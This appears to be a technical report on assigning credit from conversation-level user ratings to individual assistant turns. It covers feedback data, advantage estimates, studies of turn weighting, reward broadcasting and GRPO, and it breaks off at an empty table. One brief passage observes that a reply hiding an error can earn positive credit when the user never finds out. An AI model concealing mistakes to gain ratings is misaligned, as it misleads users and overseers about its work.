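# Credit assignment from conversation-level user feedback to individual model turns

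## What a single rating or complaint covers

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier decisions produced a later result. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, as *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts, and it remains a central difficulty of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The problem arises in conversations with AI assistants because the user and the assistant exchange many messages, but the user judges the result once, often at the end. To train the assistant on that judgement, a developer has to convert it into a judgement on each reply.

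In this report, a *turn* is everything the assistant says and does between two user messages, including any programs it runs or files it edits. *Session-level feedback* is a single rating, complaint or thank-you that covers a whole conversation or a long stretch of it.

### The forms the feedback takes

The clearest form of conversation-level feedback is a survey question about the whole session. The scope of a thumbs rating is less clear. In ChatGPT, the user clicks a thumb on one response, but OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user clicks a thumb in Claude, Anthropic likewise stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. The user may also be rating more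 than the one response. A thumbs-down on the tenth reply can express annoyance at that reply or at the conversation leading up to it. Some interfaces let users rate the conversation and individual responses separately. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a tool for contributing one's chats to a shared collection, with one pair of thumbs for the whole conversation and, in one supported chat interface, another pair for each response.

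Users also give feedback in ordinary prose, as a complaint or a word of thanks. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) collects examples from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. One developer wrote "Thanks, that fixed the build error" and then praised a second suggestion, which identifies fairly precisely what worked. Another wrote "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", which doesn't identify what failed. A single message can also give mixed feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that 5 of 443 hand-labelled user messages fell into more than one category of feedback, such as a message that called the answer good and then asked the model to continue from step 17.

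All of this feedback is scarce. Nam and colleagues followed 372 developers for nine weeks, over some 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 turns (0.6%), in 2% of the conversations. Counting messages with a positive or negative tone raised the coverage to about 8% of turns, most of it negative. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar figure from a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, just under 4% of which contained any feedback. The people who rate are also not a representative sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings of Claude, cautions that raters select themselves and may favour interactions that went notably well or badly.

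Feedback can also come late, and Sharma and colleagues' interviews with 16 users suggest why. Several participants described glancing over the output's structure and moving on, and one admitted copying and pasting without thinking when short of time. Users who miss an error this way notice it only when they rely on the result, possibly many turns later. The same participants tended to correct the latest reply. Some inexperienced ones did not know they could give feedback at all.

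### The Claude Code survey

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes shows its users the prompt "How is Claude doing this session?" By then, a user may have spent hours on several tasks. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Data usage*, a response to this prompt records only the rating, not the transcript, inputs, outputs or other session data. This means nobody can trace a "Bad" rating to a particular turn from that record alone.

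After the rating, Anthropic may ask to see the session transcript. If the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (helper models that the main assistant starts for part of a job) and the raw session log, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. An analyst with those files could try to find the turn that led to the rating. Anthropic says it does not use survey responses or transcripts shared this way to train its models, and it describes the survey as a simple measure of product satisfaction. However, it may use feedback sent through the separate `/feedback` command, which includes the full conversation history, to improve its products.

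Companies that run Claude Code can also collect their own usage records. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a survey response in those records normally includes a session identifier, a timestamp, a counter that orders events, and the user's selection. None of the listed fields identifies the turn the user had in mind. A company that also logs prompts and replies could match the rating to its session and find the reply that came just before the survey appeared, but it would still be guessing that the user was rating that reply.

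### An example conversation

An invented conversation illustrates the difficulty. A user wants to merge two spreadsheets of customers. In turn 1 the assistant asks which column identifies a customer, and the user names one. In turn 2 the assistant writes a merge that keeps only the customers who appear in both files, but doesn't mention that it drops the other rows. The user writes, "Great, now add a chart," and the assistant adds one in turn 3. The user then asks for a tidier report, and the assistant formats it in turn 4.

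Then the user asks why the total is so low. In turn 5 the assistant rechecks the work, finds that the merge dropped rows, and tells the user. The user asks for a fix, and the assistant supplies a correct script in turn 6. The user replies that they lost an afternoon to this and rates the session "Bad".

Only turn 2 was wrong. In turn 1 the model asked a necessary question, in turns 3 and 4 it did what the user wanted with the existing table, and in turns 5 and 6 it found and repaired the damage. But the user's only praise came directly after turn 2, and the complaint and rating came directly after turn 6. The complaint mentions an afternoon but doesn't identify a particular reply.

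### The problem stated formally

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states, in each of which the system chooses an action. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) applies this to dialogue. The state is the whole conversation so far, the action is the assistant's next turn, and the user's reply completes the next state. Feedback arrives only after the last turn. In the paper, this feedback is a judge's comparison of two finished conversations, whereas a survey or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button gives a score for one.

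Let $a_t$ be the model's reply at turn $t$, and let $h_t$ be the conversation before it, including the user's latest message. A conversation with $T$ turns ends in one score $R$, for example 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one. The model being trained is the *policy* $\pi(a \mid h)$, a probability distribution over replies $a$ to a history $h$. The policy can therefore give different replies to the same history, and training relies on this variation.

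Three quantities connect the final score to a single turn:

$$V(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t], \qquad Q(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t, a_t], \qquad A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t).$$

The value, $V$, is the average final score over the ways the conversation could continue from $h_t$ if the policy writes the remaining turns. $Q$ is the same average once the assistant has given the reply $a_t$. The *advantage* is the difference, $A = Q - V$. If 60 of every 100 continuations from some point end in a good rating, but only 45 of every 100 do so after one particular reply, that reply has an advantage of −0.15. $V$ is an average over the policy's own replies, so a mediocre reply has a positive advantage where the policy usually does worse.

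A *policy update* is a small change to the model's internal parameters that shifts these probabilities. In policy-gradient methods, the family behind much of this training, the change follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(h,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\right].$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make reply $a$ more likely after history $h$. The size of the advantage sets how far to move them. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, making the reply more likely in similar conversations, and a negative advantage moves them the opposite way, making it less likely. If the estimated advantage has the wrong sign, training makes a good reply less likely or a bad one more likely.

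One finished conversation supplies one value of $R$. It supplies neither $V$ nor $Q$, since both are averages over continuations that mostly never took place. Part of the score may also have nothing to do with any turn. Setting $V(h_{T+1}) = R$ once the rating is in, the definitions give

$$R = V(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(h_t, a_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t, a_t)\right].$$

The first term is the expected score given only the request, so a hard or badly specified task lowers it. The first sum adds up what the assistant's turns contributed. The second sum adds up the effects of the answers the user happened to give and of any mood or accident that affected the rating. The first term and the second sum can produce a "Bad" rating even when every assistant turn was at least as good as the policy's average.

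### Quality, credit and blame

The *credit* of a turn is how much it changed the expected outcome, compared with the other replies the model could have given at that point. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a procedure for measuring it. An evaluator returns to the exact situation before the turn, runs the conversation forward once with the actual reply and once with a reference reply, and averages the difference in final score over many repetitions. If the policy itself supplies the reference replies and writes all later turns, the result is the advantage. Using an expert's reply as the reference, or a different model for the later turns, would give a different number, so a credit score means little unless its author states these choices.

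Zhang also proves that a text log may not be enough to tell whether a turn helped or hurt. If a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions the assistant takes, and every logged conversation ends in success, the logs are consistent with two possible worlds. In one, the first action always succeeds, and the second succeeds only when the coin selects it. In the other, the roles are reversed. The average effect of choosing the first action over the second is +1/2 in one world and −1/2 in the other. An ordinary chat could come close to this if the assistant chose its reply after reading an attachment missing from the log.

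*Quality*, unlike credit, is how good the turn was in its own right, given what the assistant could know at the time. It includes whether the answer was correct, honest and what the user wanted. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with a small decision problem in which the first choice alone determines the reward. Every later action counts as optimal, but none of them contributes anything, because the alternatives lead to the same result. The same is often true of competent formatting at the end of a long job. Its quality is high, but its credit is close to zero if any other reply the model was likely to give would have led to the same rating.

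Some researchers use "quality" more broadly. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, include a turn's effect on later turns. This effect matters in an example from Lang and colleagues, where a chatbot lacks the information for a good answer and asks the user for details. A judge who sees only that turn can hardly tell whether asking was better than answering directly, because that depends on what the user says next and what the chatbot does with it. The narrower meaning is still useful here because it allows for a turn that did its own job well but changed nothing, or one that did it badly but happened to do no harm.

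Credit also depends on which outcome $R$ measures. If $R$ is the user's rating, a reply's credit is its effect on that rating, so a reply that hides an error may well have positive credit when the user never finds out. Perfect credit assignment would not fix this, because the problem comes from the choice of score.

*Blame* is how much the user holds a turn responsible, which depends on what the user noticed and understood. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct answer can annoy a developer who doesn't understand it, and an answer with a hidden mistake can please one who finds it convincing. How people combine such impressions into one rating is a question for both psychology and machine learning.

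In the spreadsheet conversation, turn 2 was already poor when the user wrote "Great", but the user had no complaint about it at that point. By the time they gave the rating, they had lost an afternoon and knew about the missing rows. Their anger may have been about the merge, the reply that admitted the mistake, or the whole session, and a rating of "Bad" fits all three.

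## Which turns a conversation rating reflects

To learn how people form an overall rating, researchers ask them to rate each turn as well as the whole conversation, then test how well the turn ratings predict the overall one. The simplest model of the process is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{R} = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t s_t.$$

$s_t$ is the rating of turn $t$, $w_t$ is that turn's weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{R}$ is the predicted conversation rating. If $b = 0$ and every weight is $1/T$, the prediction is the plain average of the turn ratings.

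The weights rise towards the end of the conversation if the latest turns influence people most (a recency effect) and fall if the earliest turns do (a primacy effect). Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that psychologists have found both effects in other kinds of judgement. Recency tends to be stronger when people judge immediately, as in a survey at the end of a chat.

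### Evidence that later turns count for more

Smith and colleagues hired crowd workers to chat with four chatbots: three versions of Facebook's BlenderBot and a model trained only on Reddit posts. The worker and the chatbot each sent six messages. After every reply, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar questions. About 68 conversations per chatbot were usable. The researchers then fitted the weighted sum by ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the squared prediction errors. Later turns generally had larger weights, which the researchers describe as a possible recency bias.

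The result has other explanations. Every conversation opened with the worker typing "Hi!", so the first reply was often a greeting and gave the worker little to judge. In another part of the study, workers chose between two models' replies at each turn, and the stronger model's lead was smallest in the first turn or two. Smith and colleagues suggest that greetings are hard to compare and that workers' earlier impressions may influence their later choices. If so, a rating of turn 6 is partly a rating of the whole conversation, and it would predict the final score well even if the worker remembered every turn equally.

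Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, also found that the end of a conversation matters more, but using outside raters. They took 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and picked three of the recommender's messages from each. Five crowd workers read each conversation and rated how relevant and interesting those messages were. They then rated the whole conversation on a separate page and couldn't go back. A film suggestion that the other person accepted in the final turn had more weight in the overall rating than the preceding turns. About 11% of the raters' written comments also mentioned success in the last exchange.

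However, these conversations were meant to find a film the person would accept, so the final suggestion may have mattered because it completed the task rather than because it came last. Raters still gave a satisfactory overall rating to 64% of the conversations they judged inefficient, meaning those with no suitable suggestion in the first three exchanges.

Siro and colleagues also found that 96% of relevant turns came from satisfactory conversations, compared with 43% of irrelevant turns. An irrelevant turn was therefore a poor guide to the overall rating. The 96% is less striking given that 26 of the 40 conversations were satisfactory. Of the rest, 6 were unsatisfactory, and the raters disagreed about 8.

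### Evidence that early turns count for more

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022, revised January 2024) found the opposite pattern. In the study, 51 users brought their own questions to a Chinese chat service, where 25 people with access to search engines played the assistant. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user rated every turn and then the whole conversation. Outside assessors later added their own ratings.

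Instead of fitting each weight separately, Chu and colleagues used a formula that can produce several patterns. For turn position, it amounts to

$$w_t = \lambda\,\frac{e^{a(t-\tau)^2}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{a(u-\tau)^2}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{T}.$$

If $\lambda = 0$, all turns count equally. Otherwise $a$ and $\tau$ determine whether the weights rise, fall, or have a peak or a dip in the middle. The researchers tested the formula by predicting which of two conversations the same user had rated higher, where one was satisfactory and the other was not. The predictions were better when early turns had more weight. As a control, they replaced the turn positions with random numbers, which improved the predictions less.

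The improvement was small, though. With the average of the outside assessors' turn ratings, accuracy in picking the right conversation rose from 66.5% under equal weights to 68.0% under position-based weights. With the users' own turn ratings, it rose from 86.6% to 87.8%. Much of the predictive power came from the quality of the turns, and their order added little.

The two results may be opposite because the studies used different types of conversation. In the search conversations, the person playing the assistant took only about three turns on average, and the first probably dealt with the question the user came with. In the chatbot conversations, the first turn was often a greeting. Neither study separates a turn's position from its function, so neither supports a general rule about first or last turns.

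The order of the questions may also have influenced the ratings. Users in Chu and colleagues' study rated the turns first, and the researchers think this led users to consult those ratings when they judged the whole conversation. This would make a weighted sum of the turn ratings seem to describe human judgement better than it does. Smith and colleagues note that collecting both ratings in one interface may have had a similar effect in their study.

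### Whether bad turns weigh more than good ones

A weight can also depend on how well a turn went. Two studies of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, approached this by predicting users' ratings of whole conversations. The first, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), collected 1,042 conversation ratings from ten users pursuing set goals, such as finding a film and playing its soundtrack. Its best model used information such as the speech recognizer's confidence and distinguished satisfactory from unsatisfactory conversations 68% of the time. Adding the plain average of estimated turn ratings raised this to 79%, although the margins of error slightly overlapped. The correlation with the exact 1-to-5 rating barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.60 (1 would mean perfect linear agreement).

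The turn estimates came from a model trained on annotators' labels. In a separate trial, those labels correlated at 0.76 with users' own ratings of the same turns. The annotators could see the user's next message, so they could take a rephrased request or a complaint into account.

A user may dislike a conversation in which most turns succeeded, and an average of the turn ratings can't explain why. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a neural network to predict turn and conversation ratings together, and to learn how much weight to give each turn. They used 3,129 conversations containing 20,167 turns. Expert annotators rated the turns, and the users rated the conversations.

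The joint network's predictions correlated at 0.70 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for the earlier method based on a plain average. In a twelve-turn example, the network gave failed turns weights between 0.087 and 0.090, and successful turns weights between 0.073 and 0.079. Equal weights would be 0.083, so even here the weighting was close to a plain average. The learned weights may also have contributed little to the improvement, since a network that predicted only the conversation rating, without any attention to individual turns, reached 0.66, well within the margin of error of the joint network's 0.70.

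Chu and colleagues again found the reverse, with better predictions when highly rated turns had more weight. They suspect that outside assessors' low ratings were less reliable. If so, the weights reflect data quality as well as user psychology. The two Alexa studies also used a voice assistant with its own typical failures, such as misrecognizing the name of a theatre. Their numbers are useful as history, but not as estimates for a coding assistant or a current chatbot.

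### What the weights mean

A weight describes an association between ratings. If $w_5 = 0.3$, among conversations with the same ratings on all the other turns, one extra point on turn 5 goes with 0.3 extra points on the overall rating. Weights can help predict a missing rating or describe how people summarize an experience. They don't measure credit, which depends on what would have happened if the assistant had replied differently.

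A turn's fitted weight can differ greatly from the effect of improving that turn. Suppose a conversation has two turns and the user's overall rating depends only on the last, so $R = s_2$. The quality of turn 1 carries over into turn 2, so $s_2 = s_1 + u$, where $u$ is random variation unrelated to turn 1. With enough conversations, the fitted weights are $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, yet improving turn 1 by one point would raise the overall rating by one point on average. The weight $w_1$ excludes this effect because it measures how $R$ varies with $s_1$ when $s_2$ is held fixed, and turn 1 affects $R$ only through $s_2$.

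This is a serious problem for long tasks, where much of the harm from an early mistake comes through its effect on later turns. In the spreadsheet conversation, the faulty merge in turn 2 affected every later turn, but a weighted sum could attribute the user's anger to turns 5 and 6 because that was when the user heard about the problem.

Turn ratings have a weakness too, because they depend on what the rater knows at the time. The same user would probably have rated turn 2 highly when it appeared and lower at the end of the conversation. The same reply would then have two different values of $s_2$, and no choice of weights could recover the user's later knowledge from the earlier score.

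Some faults don't belong to any single turn. In a study by Siro and colleagues, one rater complained that the recommender made good suggestions but kept repeating them. Each message might deserve a high rating on its own, and a sum of separate turn ratings doesn't capture the repetition. In the same study, the two questions about individual turns accounted for 58% of the variation in overall ratings, while four questions about the whole conversation accounted for 83%. Part of that gap may arise because the raters answered the whole-conversation questions together with the overall one.

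The user's decision to continue or stop also carries information that turn ratings leave out. Chu and colleagues built a model in which the probability of continuing is the user's remaining patience multiplied by the probability that they are not yet satisfied. With the outside assessors' turn ratings, the model picked the preferred conversation 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for their best weighted sum. It brought no significant improvement with the users' own turn ratings.

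A developer could still use fitted weights to divide a session score among turns, but the division would reflect how people form ratings. If the weights favoured the last turn, training could reward a pleasing ending regardless of what caused the outcome.

### Differences between raters

Using outside raters is cheaper than asking users, but they often judge a conversation differently from the user. In Chu and colleagues' study, three assessors rated each conversation. Even when all three gave the same grade on the five-point scale, the user's grade matched theirs for only 62% of conversations and 71% of turns. Agreement rose to about 91% for both after the researchers merged the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". This suggests that outside raters can often tell whether a user was content, but not how content.

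Chu and colleagues looked for the reasons behind large disagreements. Users most often objected that an answer was too short to be useful. Some objected to slow replies, and one to an aggressive tone. Assessors read the finished text without waiting for the replies, so they may easily overlook a delay that annoyed the user.

Taking part in a conversation can also make its faults more obvious. Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot with the model trained only on Reddit. That model's replies often made little sense in context. When workers chatted and chose between the two models' replies, they chose BlenderBot's more often in 93% of conversations, but workers who read pairs of finished conversations preferred BlenderBot only 70% of the time. Smith and colleagues suggest that people have more trouble noticing nonsensical replies when they weren't part of the conversation.

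All of these studies predate current assistants, and in two of them a person wrote the replies. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses newer conversations, between 115 Chinese speakers and assistants based on large language models. The participants, many of them students, planned recipes, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill. After each conversation, they rated the assistant's turns from 1 to 5. About 84% of the 8,060 ratings were 4 or 5. The conversations also appear in a 2025 paper, so these assistants are not the latest either. Wang and colleagues report no overall satisfaction rating for the conversations, so the data cannot show whether users of such assistants give more weight to the last turn.

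One person's rating is difficult to predict. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-8B, predict the ratings that 90 users gave to 6,474 turns. When the model had general instructions but no information about the user's past ratings, its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.21 with the real ones. A much cruder method, copying the score the same user had given a similar turn in another task, reached 0.33. This suggests that a rating depends considerably on who gives it. Some users may reserve a 5 for an exceptional answer, while others give it to any answer that works.

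Giving the judge a summary of the user's earlier ratings and adjusting its scores to that user's habits raised the correlation to 0.36. The personalized judge was also better at detecting unsatisfactory turns, with an F1 score of 0.37 compared with 0.30 for the best general judge. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the personalized method reached a correlation of 0.42 on a smaller set of 20 users. Wang and colleagues tested the judge without user history only on Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear how well a stronger model would do from the conversation alone.

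They then used the personalized Qwen3-8B judge to compare newer assistants. Their benchmark, PersTurnBench, takes 300 points from the recorded conversations and replaces the assistant's reply at each one with a reply from another model. The judge predicts how the original user would rate the new reply. Comparing different replies to the same history is closer to measuring credit than fitting weights to finished conversations is. But the benchmark stops after the new reply, and the judge predicts only the user's satisfaction with that turn. An error that would cause trouble three turns later therefore lowers the predicted rating only if the judge detects it immediately.

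## Giving every turn the same score

The simplest way to turn a session score into turn scores is to copy it to every turn, which is called *broadcasting*. If the user rates the spreadsheet conversation "Bad", all six turns receive the same penalty, although only turn 2 was wrong. Broadcasting is the usual choice because it needs no information about what caused the rating. For example, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the customer in financial sales calls in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*. When their reward model returns a single number for a dialogue, the program gives that number to every turn.

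A developer could instead give the whole score to the last turn and nothing to the others. In the spreadsheet conversation, this would penalize turn 6, the correct fix, and leave turn 2 untouched. A compromise is to make the score fade with distance from the end:

$$r_t = \gamma^{T-t} R, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a "Bad" rating counted as −1, turn 6 receives −1 and turn 2 about −0.66. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains tool-using assistants with simulated users, includes this kind of fading in its method to favour replies that reach a good outcome sooner. With negative scores the effect reverses, because an early mistake is penalised less if the conversation takes longer to fail. Both variants also give late turns more weight, whether or not those turns caused the score.

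### Why broadcasting works on average

Broadcasting ignores the differences between turns, yet under some conditions it produces the same average policy update as the true advantages would. This follows from the policy-gradient identity:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

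The left side is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise its average score. The middle expression is broadcasting, which uses the same $R$ at every turn. The right side uses a separate advantage for each turn.

Two steps lead from the middle to the right. Among all the conversations in which the policy gives reply $a_t$ after history $h_t$, the average of $R$ is $Q(h_t, a_t)$ by definition, so $Q$ can replace $R$. Whatever happened in later turns averages out. The second step subtracts $V(h_t)$, which changes nothing on average because it is the same for every reply at that point, and the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1:

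$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The argument requires conversations sampled from the current model, since $Q$ and $V$ are averages over what that model does, and enough of them to estimate those averages well. The identity holds without centring the scores (subtracting the average score from each), but centring makes it much more useful. If a good rating counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, training on uncentred scores makes every reply in a well-rated conversation more likely, and relies on a large sample to separate the replies that contributed to the rating from those that didn't.

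### A worked example

Suppose the model gives a wrong reply at a certain point in 20% of conversations. Users rate the session good 80% of the time after a correct reply and 30% of the time after a wrong one. Out of 100 sessions, the expected numbers are:

| Reply at this point | Good rating | Bad rating | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

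The average score is 0.7, so after centring, a good session counts as +0.3 and a bad one as −0.7. A correct reply then receives $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = +0.10$ on average, and a wrong reply receives $0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = -0.40$. These averages equal the replies' advantages, $0.8 - 0.7$ and $0.3 - 0.7$.

Individual labels are much less reliable than the averages. At this point in the conversation, 16 of the 30 badly rated sessions (53%) contain a correct reply, and 6 of the 70 well rated sessions (8.6%) contain the error.

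Some training methods only imitate good sessions. A model that copied these 70 sessions perfectly would make the error 8.6% of the time, down from 20%. Further training on the same sessions couldn't lower the rate, because the model would still be imitating the errors in them. If the improved model held new conversations and users rated them in the same way, a second round of imitation would lower the rate to 3.4%.

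The benefit of imitating well-rated sessions depends on how strongly the turn affects the rating. Suppose users gave a good rating 71% of the time after a correct reply and 66% of the time after a wrong one. The overall rate of good ratings would again be 70%, but the error would appear in 18.9% of the good sessions, so imitating them would barely lower the error rate from 20%.

Training that penalizes every reply in bad sessions would lower the probability of 16 correct replies and 14 wrong ones. But a wrong reply has a 70% chance of being penalized, compared with 20% for a correct one, so if the current model produced the sessions, the average update still favours the correct reply.

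This protection can disappear when the sessions come from another model. Suppose a new model gives the correct reply half the time and only two replies are possible. The log contains more penalties for the correct reply than for the wrong one, so training on them makes the new model worse. Only a model that is already correct more than 53% of the time improves. Including the good sessions and centring the scores solves the problem in this example, because the correct replies then have a total score of +8 and the wrong ones −8. A real model can choose among many other replies, and a penalty on one doesn't show which should replace it.

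### Why long conversations need more data

Zhang gives the example of an assistant that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty. In one software-engineering setup the survey mentions, the assistant averaged about 64 turns per task. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the centred score to show what a turn receives besides its own advantage:

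$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \left[R - Q(h_t,a_t)\right] + A(h_t,a_t) + \left[V(h_t) - \mathbb{E}[R]\right].$$

The first bracket is the effect of all chance events after the turn, and the last is the effect of the situation before it. Either can outweigh the advantage and reverse the sign of the turn's score. In the example above, a correct reply in a bad session has an advantage of +0.1, but later events contribute −0.8, so the reply receives −0.7.

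A good reply can have a negative average score because of a problem from an earlier turn. Suppose 70% of spreadsheet conversations end well overall, but only 30% do after the faulty merge. A particularly good recovery at turn 5 raises the chance to 40%, so its advantage is +0.1, but its broadcast score averages −0.3. That is still better than the −0.4 average for the model's replies at that point, and with many samples from the same point, the shared penalty from the merge would cancel out. But *Not Every User Says It All* points out that when users write free text, two sampled conversations almost never reach an identical history. The model has to learn that the recovery is better from conversations that are only similar.

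*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) analyses how much noise this adds. It calls a turn routine if every reply the model might give there leads to the same distribution of final scores. For example, once a coding assistant has decided to inspect a test failure, it may not matter whether it runs all the tests or only the one that failed. A routine turn has a true advantage of zero, but broadcasting still gives it the session's score. The effect of that score cancels out over many conversations, but in each one it shifts the model's parameters at random.

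The *decision density* $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that aren't routine. Pernot and Retault compare the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the two kinds of update, meaning the size of the average update divided by its random variation. If the turn advantages are exact, then under their assumptions

$$\frac{\text{SNR with turn advantages}}{\text{SNR with broadcasting}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

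Adding routine turns doesn't change the signal, but it increases the variance of the broadcast update roughly in proportion to their number. If the same few decisions are spread over ten times as many turns, a developer therefore needs roughly ten times as many conversations for equally reliable updates. But broadcasting can remain competitive in a long conversation where most turns affect the outcome.

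The formula was tested in an artificial maze where only some doors matter. With one decisive choice in every 51 turns, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 17.4 times as high with exact turn advantages as with broadcasting, compared with 2.3 times when every choice mattered. The difference in training was smaller. Broadcasting took about twice as many training steps at the lowest density of decisive choices, and about the same number when every choice mattered. These step counts exclude the additional simulations used to estimate the turn advantages. The learner was a small neural network, and the work did not measure how often decisive choices occur in real assistant conversations, so how much broadcasting would hurt a chat assistant's training remains unknown.

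### Comparing several conversations from one prompt

One way to reduce the noise is to compare conversations that start from the same request. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, does this without training a separate model to predict outcomes. For each prompt, the current model produces a group of $G$ *rollouts*, complete conversations that usually involve a simulated user. Each rollout receives a score $R_i$, and its advantage is

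$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. In the ordinary version, every turn of rollout $i$ receives $\hat{A}_i$, so GRPO is a form of broadcasting. If five of eight rollouts succeed, every turn in the successful ones gets +0.77 and every turn in the failed ones gets −1.29.

All eight conversations begin with the same request, so its difficulty cancels out when GRPO compares their scores. Differences that arise later still affect the comparison. By turn 5, one conversation may contain a broken merge and another a correct one, but GRPO compares only their final scores.

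The group also has to contain both successes and failures. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that the training signal vanishes when all the rollouts receive the same reward. If 95% of conversations on an easy request succeed, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no failures, and the model learns nothing from them.

Logs from a deployed assistant don't contain such groups. The user made each request once, the assistant gave one reply, and the conversation continued in one way. In a group of one, the score equals the average, so the difference between them is zero.

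A developer could compare each session with the average of all the others, but then differences between tasks would affect the scores again. Suppose half the sessions are simple rewriting jobs that users rate good 90% of the time, and half are debugging jobs they rate good 50% of the time. The overall average is 70%, so rewriting replies would receive +0.2 on average and debugging replies −0.2, even if all of them were as good as the model's usual work on that task. Comparing many replies to the same request would remove this bias, but the log has only one reply to each request.

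Logs also often come from an older version of the model. The standard correction weights each conversation by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, which is the product of the ratios for all the replies. If the new model is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to give each of 20 replies, the conversation's weight is about 38, and if it is 0.8 times as likely, about 0.01. A few conversations can therefore dominate the update. Common training methods limit the ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, but as Li, Cao and colleagues point out, the product of these limited ratios is no longer the correct weight for the conversation.

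One approach is to generate the missing alternatives. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) takes contexts from real logs, has a model write several replies to each, and applies GRPO to them. This makes a comparison possible, but a reward function scores the new replies because the original user never saw them.

Developers can also use a training method that doesn't need comparisons. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) trains on logs with one reply per context, using either REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, or KTO, which requires only a good or bad label for each reply. The study takes its labels from users' later reactions. If a developer instead copied each session's rating to all its replies, KTO would also accept those labels, including the bad labels on 16 correct replies in the worked example.

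### Adding a reward for each turn

A more direct remedy is to score the turns separately and combine those scores with the session score. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. The first uses only the final outcome. The second adds the turn rewards to the outcome and gives the total as one score at the end. The third gives each turn reward at its own turn and the outcome at the end. The second and third can contain the same total reward, so comparing them helps isolate the benefit of knowing which turn earned each reward.

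In their simplest experiment, a language model could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer a question. The turn reward checked whether the search had worked and whether the results contained the answer. To combine the rewards, Wei and colleagues used a multi-turn version of GRPO that compares alternative actions at each turn and adds their advantages to the outcome's:

$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} \hat{A}^{\text{turn}}_{i,l} + \alpha^{K-k}\hat{A}^{\text{outcome}}_i.$$

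Here $K$ is the number of turns, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later rewards count. A search therefore gets credit for both its own result and the answer that followed.

Their other experiments used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final outcome. One used questions that allowed up to four turns, and the other used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them.

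| Experiment and measure | Outcome only | Turn rewards merged into final score | Separate turn rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
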